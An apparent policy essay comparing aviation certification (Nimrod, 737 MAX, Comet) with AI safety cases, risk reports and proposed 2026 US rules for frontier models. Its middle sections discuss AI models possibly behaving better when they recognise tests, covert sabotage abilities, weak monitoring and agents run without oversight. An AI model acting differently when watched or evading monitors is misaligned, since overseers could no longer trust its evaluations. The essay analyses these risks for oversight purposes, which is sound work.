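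Habli, one of the three critics, also wrote a broader alternative with other York researchers, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social and ethical arguments to the technical ones. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including paying attention to context and matching effort to the risk.

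For the hospital that uses a model to summarize discharge letters, such a case might begin by identifying who benefits from faster summaries and which patients bear the risk of an omission. It would then cover the hospital's procedures, the checking program and the model. The York researchers intend the approach for general-purpose models as well as narrow ones, but a case for a general-purpose model would have to cover settings its developer may know nothing about.

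### The Nimrod and the danger of arguing for safety

A safety case can be poor even when work on it starts early and follows established practice, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the fire most likely started when escaped fuel touched a very hot air duct.

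BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It was meant to find dangers like this one. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE Systems handed over its part of the work, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and it did not make this clear to its customer. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

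Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that the form of a safety case encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and explain away the rest. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will look for signs that it is. In hazard analysis, the engineer instead starts by looking for ways the aircraft could kill someone.

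Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one includes that question. If engineers must look for defeaters, and independent reviewers assume the system is unsafe until convinced, the process should work against the bias. On this view, the Nimrod team did a safety case badly, and a team with the same attitude could have filled in a hazard analysis or a compliance checklist just as carelessly. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases in a shorter, more accessible form and renaming them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

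The defense is reasonable, but it needs evidence that organizations usually do safety cases well. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners are not ideal judges of this, because the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case presumably also considered their work useful. Independent reviewers are a remedy only if they have the time, knowledge and authority to object.

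AI companies may be even more prone to this bias. A delay costs them money and lets competitors get ahead, and the same company usually trains the model, tests it and writes the safety case. Their models don't have the Nimrod's 30 years of service, but a few months of use without a disaster could have a similar effect on people who want to release the next model.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

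In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt proposes that companies publish a report that sets out the evidence and estimates the risk, whatever the estimate turns out to be. An honest risk report can conclude that a model is dangerous, but a safety case has to argue that the model is safe, so a company that intends to release a dangerous model anyway has a reason to distort the argument.

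*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a related doubt about asking outsiders to verify safety cases. Cotra works for METR, which evaluates AI models and investigates their risks, but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra finds companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove. No company publishes claims that cover all the important questions about that risk. Many companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

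Cotra proposes that investigators publish enough evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions. Other companies could then try the same safety measures, and outside scientists with no stake in a release could join the discussion. Readers could also tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. METR's own investigations don't fully meet this standard. For example, its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, described the methods but left out the prompts the investigators used.

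Neither proposal removes the need for an argument. A reader with 500 pages of evidence still needs to know why the company thinks the risk is 1% and not 10%. The main difference is that the writer of a risk report doesn't have to defend a required conclusion.

AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which describe what they plan to do, and system cards, which report tests of particular models. Anthropic went further in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. It later published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then wider risk reports, the first of which was its *Risk Report* (2026), dated February.

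An aircraft maker whose evidence falls short doesn't get a certificate, but publishing a safety argument doesn't commit an AI company to stopping if the argument fails. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's safety framework. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

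### What Anthropic claimed in August 2026

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the closest thing to a safety case that a frontier developer has published. Its 186 pages cover misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Despite its title, the section on misalignment has the structure of a safety case. It defines the threats, makes eight claims and explains how they combine. The first six rely on much the same kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues described:

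| Anthropic's claim, in short | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Limited ability |
| The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Good behavior |
| Severe misalignment that affects the models everywhere and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely | Good behavior |
| The expected harm from unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Good behavior |
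| Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that affects the models everywhere | Safeguards |

The other two claims are that the threat analysis is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low. The claim about the analysis has the same role as the claim in the altitude hold case that the engineers found every hazard, and it is just as hard to prove.

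Anthropic's claim that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely depends on several weaker claims. These draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, the training of the new models, and alignment tests of those models. Each alone makes severe misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose assessors start with a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4. They then get two reassuring results, each five times as likely to come from a sound model as from a misaligned one. If the results are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 100, or about 1%. If the second result would follow from the first anyway, it adds nothing, and the chance falls only to about 5%.

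The experience with earlier models and the tests of the new ones could well share a flaw. If models behave better when they recognize a test, the new models may seem safer than they are, and the earlier ones may have too. This possibility is one of four limitations Anthropic lists, all of which would be defeaters in a safety case. The others are that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

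The report also covers problems in development, which partly answers Feakins and colleagues. Mowshowitz discusses several of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, and a production training run had trained directly on misaligned behavior. In another incident, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic could not have learned about these problems from test scores alone.

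### What the reviewers accepted

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the model's awareness of being tested, which it thought might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic sent a revised version in March, which METR also reviewed. Two months later, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic again planned changes. This exchange somewhat resembles the one between an aircraft maker and a regulator, except that METR could not withhold approval.

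Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report more critically. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards.

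The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. This seriously weakens the report's support for its conclusions, because a method that would produce much the same result for a safe model and a dangerous one provides little evidence about either. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of that version had less reason for doubt than the reviewers did.

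Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's account of its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and the changes it prompted did not affect the conclusions, but a reviewer who knows the company has a veto may still write more cautiously. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

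Reviewers had much more access when they examined the section on automated AI research, which covers the concern that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can manage the risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

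Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold as it learns more, but a reviewer then has to judge both whether the new threshold is sensible and whether the models have crossed it.

In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk but not with all of its reasoning. For misalignment, METR found the inability argument most convincing, but that argument will weaken as models improve. If Anthropic's models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe covertly, the company will have to rely on its safeguards and its evidence about how the models behave. Jurkovic and colleagues judged that evidence inadequate even for the models of July 2026.

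## Who approves a release, and on what evidence

METR could criticize Anthropic's risk reports but had no power to stop a release. The FAA can keep an airliner out of service until its maker shows the plane meets the rules, and it can ground the whole fleet afterward. Several proposals since 2024 would give governments some version of these powers over frontier AI models.

### How an airliner gets permission to fly

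The certification basis for a US airliner includes a rule that everyone must be able to leave a full plane within 90 seconds using no more than half of its exits. In the certification plan, the manufacturer might propose to show this by timing volunteers as they evacuate in the dark. If the volunteers take 95 seconds, the manufacturer can't raise the limit to 100 afterward.

A manufacturer that changes an existing design can usually amend the old type certificate, and the unchanged parts may have to meet only older rules. Boeing won approval for the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967.

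After approving a type of aircraft, the FAA can still order airlines to inspect it, repair it or, in an emergency, stop flying it. In January 2013, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in the United States after batteries overheated on two aircraft. Flights resumed a few months later, after Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every test and drawing itself, so US law allows it to delegate some of this work. For decades it appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who reported to the agency on this work. Under a newer arrangement, Organization Designation Authorization, the company chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

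Delegating checks to the manufacturer's employees uses the people who know the design best and keeps projects from waiting for a few government specialists. But those employees depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. The FAA can keep the most important checks for itself, but it has to know which ones those are, and much of what it knows comes from the manufacturer.

### A type certificate for an AI model

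*Certified Safe* (2024) follows FAA type certification more closely than the later proposals do. It covers any AI model that a company plans to train with more than some large amount of computing power.

The company first needs a Training Authorization. To get one, it describes the model, gives a training schedule, estimates how the model's abilities will develop and shows that agreed security measures are in place. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator and the company write a certification basis and a plan, in which the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release and the company designs an experiment for each requirement. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If they are satisfactory, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states the conditions of legal use, along with instructions for keeping the model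 safe after release.

Suppose one requirement is that the model must not give a novice useful help in making a nerve agent. To test this, the company might propose that experts spend 200 hours trying to get around the model's safeguards. The regulator could reject 200 hours as too few, but would have to do so before seeing the results.

The scheme starts before training because a finished model can do harm without a public release. Someone might steal it, or the company might use it internally. An unapproved airliner parked in a hangar is much less dangerous.

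*Certified Safe* also lists the main obstacles, including writing a complete and testable set of requirements, designing reliable experiments for them, and choosing a computing threshold that doesn't cover safe models. Aviation took decades to solve its equivalent problems, but an AI regulator would have to solve them while companies waited for permission to release their models.

### What Anthropic asked for in June 2026

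In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic (2026) published a framework of recommendations and options for lawmakers alongside the essay. It resembles type certification less than the essay suggests. Developers would test their own models, publish the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to bring in an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the most capable models, and would publish a review.

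The proposed framework would let a company release a model without waiting for anyone's approval. An agency could act afterward if it found one of four violations: missing documents, an unqualified evaluator or one with a conflict of interest, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding by the company or the evaluator of significant catastrophic risk. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026) described the proposal as an independent investigation of each large model before its public launch, but the framework contains no such step.

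The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second safeguard would restrict the agency in a way the FAA would not accept when judging an airliner, because the agency could not act on its experts' view that a model was dangerous if the paperwork was complete and neither the company nor a competent evaluator agreed with them.

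### From a voluntary order to a bill

US policy in June 2026 was much less strict. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, companies could choose to share models with government testers a month before release. SiliconANGLE reports that the order emphasized the intelligence agencies' role in testing for cybersecurity risks but made no testing mandatory. Amodei welcomed it as a small step.

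Later that month, a House committee approved a bill to put the federal AI standards center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration also temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so the government could evidently limit a model's availability even without an approval system.

On July 23, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and five original cosponsors from both parties proposed a broader bill, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier would assess a developer's safety practices, including its internal use of models, at least every six months.

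The bill has no type certificate either. A developer would publish a report on a new model before or at the time of its release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would have to show adequate evidence if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and a suspension that long under the bill would need a final order and six renewals.

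The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

| | Approval before release? | Who examines the evidence? | What can the government do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certification | Yes | FAA staff and company employees acting for them | Refuse a certificate or ground a fleet |
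| *Certified Safe* | Yes, and before training | A regulator | Refuse permission to train or release |
| Anthropic's framework | No | Independent evaluators | Penalize listed violations, in extreme cases by restricting a model |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Licensed verifiers hired by the developer | Suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Order of June 2 | No | Government testers, if the company volunteers | Nothing mandatory |

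The bill also departs from aviation in its definition of acceptable risk. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 1,000 people. The expected loss is one life a year, so the model passes easily even if each life is valued at $10 million. An aircraft maker can't justify a dangerous flight control system by citing the benefits of cheap travel. The Commerce Department could write stricter minimum requirements, but developers could use the definition to argue against them.

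None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI had by then endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on developers in the areas it covers, which gives OpenAI an interest in it beyond safety. Anthropic says Congress should block state laws only if it passes a rigorous federal one (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

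In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still proposed only principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them. Amodei still wants testing and auditing, but now also wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with access like an employee's, and a limit on how fast AI systems improve their own successors.

### Which models the thresholds would catch

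Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act sets a compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figures include reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the company's largest models may still have used more.

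Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore fall outside the bill's definition of a frontier model. The company would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained at least one model above the bill's threshold, but it would not have to publish the bill's release report for the smaller models. The Secretary could not suspend those models under the bill unless they derived from a model already under an order. Anthropic's own threshold could still cover them if they used more than 10²⁵ operations.

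The gap would probably widen. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's framework includes a yearly review and could switch to a threshold based on abilities. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called that law's threshold of 10²⁶ an acceptable start but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models, and many of the models it missed were Anthropic's.

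Aviation regulators have less trouble deciding what to regulate, because an airliner needs a certificate no matter how little it costs to build. A threshold based on an AI model's abilities would be closer to aviation's approach, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the testing requirement applied to it.

### Testing without an explanation

Amodei asks for "technical testing and auditing" in the June essay. Neither the essay nor the framework would require a developer to explain how its model produces its behavior. In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early for governments to require this.

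The framework does require some understanding of the argument that the whole system is safe, though not of the network. In its risk reports, a company would have to describe the threats it considered, how its models' abilities relate to them, and the risk that remains after safeguards. Readers should be able to follow most of this reasoning from public information and reach a similar conclusion about the risk.

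Whether tests are enough depends on which of the four risks is being assessed. A company can have experts measure how much a model helps people build biological weapons, and limit access if it helps too much. Loss of control is harder to test for, because the dangerous behavior might appear only when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested. A regulator that required only tests could therefore approve a model whose worst behavior they can't reach. It could require near-complete understanding instead, but then it could not approve any current frontier model. It could at least make developers identify which claims in a risk report depend entirely on tests.

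### Can anyone certify an open-ended system?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that testing before release can't establish what an AI system will do afterward. He made this objection in May, before the executive order and Anthropic's proposal, in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026). He argues that regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. He compares this approach to imprisoning people because they are capable of crime.

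Stoica would keep tests before release as a baseline and put most of the effort into independent monitoring of real use, with liability for harm and protection for companies that report problems promptly. He is co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, Databricks and Anyscale. Arena ranks AI models using people's comparisons of their answers, so it could benefit from demand for continuous evaluation. Databricks and Anyscale sell tools for building and running AI and could lose business if approval slowed their customers.

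Stoica's objection is decisive against a certificate that declares a general-purpose model safe for every use. It is weaker against the June proposal, which covers four kinds of harm. Testers don't have to imagine every conversation to find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack on a power company. The comparison with imprisonment also overlooks licensing. Pilots have to pass tests before they carry passengers, and Stoica says society requires qualifications for driving and medicine. Liability, his other main tool, works poorly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

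Aviation uses both approaches. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design, then monitors how it performs in service. Even Stoica's name for his alternative, a "safety management system", is a standard aviation term.

### Delay, capture and the missing standards

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He expects AI models to wait for approval while China, without the same constraints, gets ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He also accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, that is, of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Sacks invests in technology startups, so he has reason to prefer light regulation.

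The worry about delay is reasonable. If a model stays competitive for six months, a one-month review takes up a sixth of that time, and a review as long as an airliner's would take several times longer than the full six months. But this worry applies mainly to a scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, since neither Anthropic's framework nor the FRONTIER Act would make a company wait for approval. A law that did could give regulators a deadline. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 US drug law gave regulators only 60 days to reject a new drug, though Congress later extended this to 180 because the public wanted more protection.

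Kahn, who edits AI coverage at Fortune, replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. Those rules show that China regulates AI, but not that it would hold back a powerful model for safety testing.

Amodei answers the charge of capture by noting that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies. The framework's thresholds do exempt them, although a startup with little revenue would lose its exemption once it spent more than $1 billion a year. Anthropic still has a large interest in the outcome. Kahn reports that its sales had reached an annual rate of $65 billion in August, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, suspects a market leader of wanting to "freeze the market". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a September response to a later Amodei essay, Karpf (2026) asks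 whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. The airliner market is less reassuring, since Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. The cost of developing an airliner probably explains that concentration better than the cost of certifying it, and training frontier models is also very expensive. Exemptions for small companies don't prevent a subtler kind of capture, in which regulators and evaluators learn most of what they know about frontier models from the few companies that build them.

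Both sides also face a shortage of agreed tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a policy framework from OpenAI and found that the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would assess models mostly did not exist yet. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators "does not yet exist".

Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own tests, and the Commerce Department would judge them when it granted a license. The FAA does something similar when it writes special conditions for a new technology, but it applies the same conditions to everyone on a project. AI developers under the Act could look for the verifier with the easiest tests. Anthropic's framework addresses this by having an agency rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random.

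### The 737 MAX

An experienced regulator with full legal powers can still approve a dangerous product, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The airplane's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The airplane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

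On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the airplane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

In its early form, MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and it acted only if a second signal showed a high load on the airplane. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the load requirement, and allowed movements of up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement but the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could act again seconds later.

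Boeing's hazard assessment rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Had Boeing rated it catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor. The lower rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor fault behind it. The test pilots therefore didn't face the false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that the Lion Air crew did.

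Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. The House transportation committee found that in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't share the pilot's finding with the FAA. The committee also reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if the MAX required simulator training, which gave the company a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training.

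The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but key certification engineers did not. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The panel also saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had experienced such pressure.

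The reviews disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House committee called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and wanted major changes. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary found the certification system effective overall and advised keeping delegation, with improvements. Both positions are compatible with the finding about information, since FAA engineers working from the same documents could have made the same mistake without delegation.

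The FAA was also late to ground the fleet. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency told pilots how to respond to a runaway stabilizer and let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded it on March 13, after most of the world had done so.

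When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and did nothing if they differed substantially. It could act only once each time the nose rose too high, and only weakly enough that pilots could overcome it with the control column. Pilots now had to train in a simulator. A law passed the next month gave the FAA a say in which company employees act on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with them. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to review assumptions about pilots before delegating certain checks.

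### When the developer supplies the evidence

AI companies supply most of the evidence about their own models, as Boeing did for MCAS. An evaluator who reviewed only Boeing's hazard assessment would have read about a limited system that pilots could easily correct. The assessment didn't adequately reflect the most important evidence, which was a simulator result and a design change. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators access to models and the right to ask questions, but they would have to suspect that a result like Boeing's existed before they could ask about it.

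Evaluators working inside a company are more likely to come across such things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Boeing's delegated engineers had access but worked for Boeing, and the FAA's independent staff were poorly informed. Embedded evaluators could have both access and independence, provided the company can't dismiss them for what they find, but a voluntary arrangement doesn't give them that protection.

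Boeing's rating of MCAS also determined how closely everyone else examined it. An AI company's own capability tests often have the same effect, because a model that scores below a danger threshold needs fewer safeguards. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one such threshold when the company said they had not. Outsiders should therefore check the results that place a model in a lower-risk category at least as carefully as they check the safeguards on higher-risk models.

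MCAS became about four times as powerful after engineers first assessed it. AI models change in similar ways when a company gives them new tools or lets them work longer without supervision. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", but the developer would decide whether a change was substantial, using its own process within criteria set by the Commerce Department. Boeing had also considered the effect of its change to MCAS and kept the same hazard rating.

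Companies that rely on people to supervise AI agents make an assumption much like Boeing's about pilots. A company might assume that an engineer will notice within a minute when an agent starts deleting the wrong files. It could test this by introducing the fault without warning while the engineer is handling other alerts, then give the regulator every result, including the slowest response times.

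## What aviation learned from accidents and service experience

For most of aviation's history, people flew in aircraft while engineers were still learning to understand them. Many older aviation rules followed accidents, and Congress changed how the FAA certifies airliners after the 737 MAX crashes. People who recommend aviation as a model for AI usually have the present industry in mind, with its hazard analyses and traceable requirements. Looking only at these practices can give the impression that engineers understood aircraft before they let people fly in them.

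### From the first flight to the first certificate

The Wright brothers studied flight carefully before they attempted it. In 1901, they found that published figures for lift were unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes in it. The tests showed which wings worked but not why. In 1918, 15 years after the brothers' first powered flight, Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory for calculating the lift of a wing.

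In September 1908, Orville Wright was demonstrating an airplane to the US Army when a propeller split and struck a wire that braced the tail. The airplane crashed, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, who became the first person to die in a powered airplane crash. Between 1918 and 1927, more than 30 pilots died flying the US mail, often in bad weather and with few instruments.

Until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, anyone in the United States could sell an airplane without showing the design to the federal government. Manufacturers and airlines asked for regulation because crashes frightened away passengers and insurers. In March 1927, more than 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, the Commerce Department issued its first type certificate, for a small biplane called the Airster.

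Certification did not make flying safe right away. In a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, John Downer (2017) counts 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, or roughly one for every million miles flown. At that rate, a pilot who flew 100,000 miles a year (1,000 hours at 100 miles per hour) would have had about a one-in-ten chance of a fatal accident each year.

### The Comet

By the 1950s, engineers had much better theory and far more demanding tests. The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner, shows how much these helped them achieve. It flew much higher than most propeller airliners, in thinner air, so the air in the cabin pushed outward on the walls with unusual force on every flight.

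De Havilland knew that a burst cabin would destroy the Comet. British rules required the cabin to withstand twice its normal pressure, and the company designed it for two and a half times. It reasoned that a cabin this strong would not wear out at normal pressure. In 1953, it pressurized a test section of the fuselage 16,000 times before the metal cracked at the corner of a window. That was more than the number of flights the company expected a Comet to make in its working life.

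On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights. A committee couldn't establish the cause but thought an engine fire was most likely, and engineers made dozens of modifications. Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The first airplane had made about 1,290 pressurized flights and the second about 900.

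Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment then lowered a third Comet's fuselage into a water tank. They pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights while jacks flexed the wings. They used water because compressed air would have blown the cabin apart and destroyed the evidence. After about 3,060 flights, some real and some simulated, the cabin split open at the corner of a cutout in its side. The Royal Navy meanwhile raised most of the Elba wreckage from the sea, and investigators traced the break to an opening in the roof for radio aerials.

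A public inquiry led by Lord Cohen concluded in 1955 that metal fatigue had caused the Elba crash and probably the one near Naples. The stress at the window corners had reached about 70% of the metal's breaking strength, well above de Havilland's estimate. The inquiry also heard that the company's test had been so misleading because de Havilland had earlier pressurized the same test section to twice the normal level. This slightly stretched the metal around the corners and left it compressed when the pressure was released, which made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not had the same treatment.

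The inquiry did not find de Havilland negligent. Engineers had known about metal fatigue since they studied broken railway axles in the nineteenth century, and the company had tested for it, but they did not have a good understanding of how it would affect this cabin. Afterward, designers increasingly assumed that cracks would form, and they built fuselages in which a crack should stop or become visible before it was dangerous.

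### How the risk fell

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT have calculated how many times passengers worldwide boarded an airliner for each passenger who died in an accident or attack:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by roughly half or more each decade, and by a factor of almost 40 overall. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from lessons learned from accidents and how much came from better engines, radar and simulators. The two often went together, because accidents showed airlines which equipment they needed. For example, after a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, the FAA required alarms that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

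### Downer's explanation

Downer (2024), who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* that engineers should not be able to make airliners as reliable as they plainly are, because no test or model can reproduce the real world completely. Engineers have to decide which differences between a test and the real world matter. De Havilland wrongly assumed that the history of its test section did not matter, though it had no reason to think otherwise.

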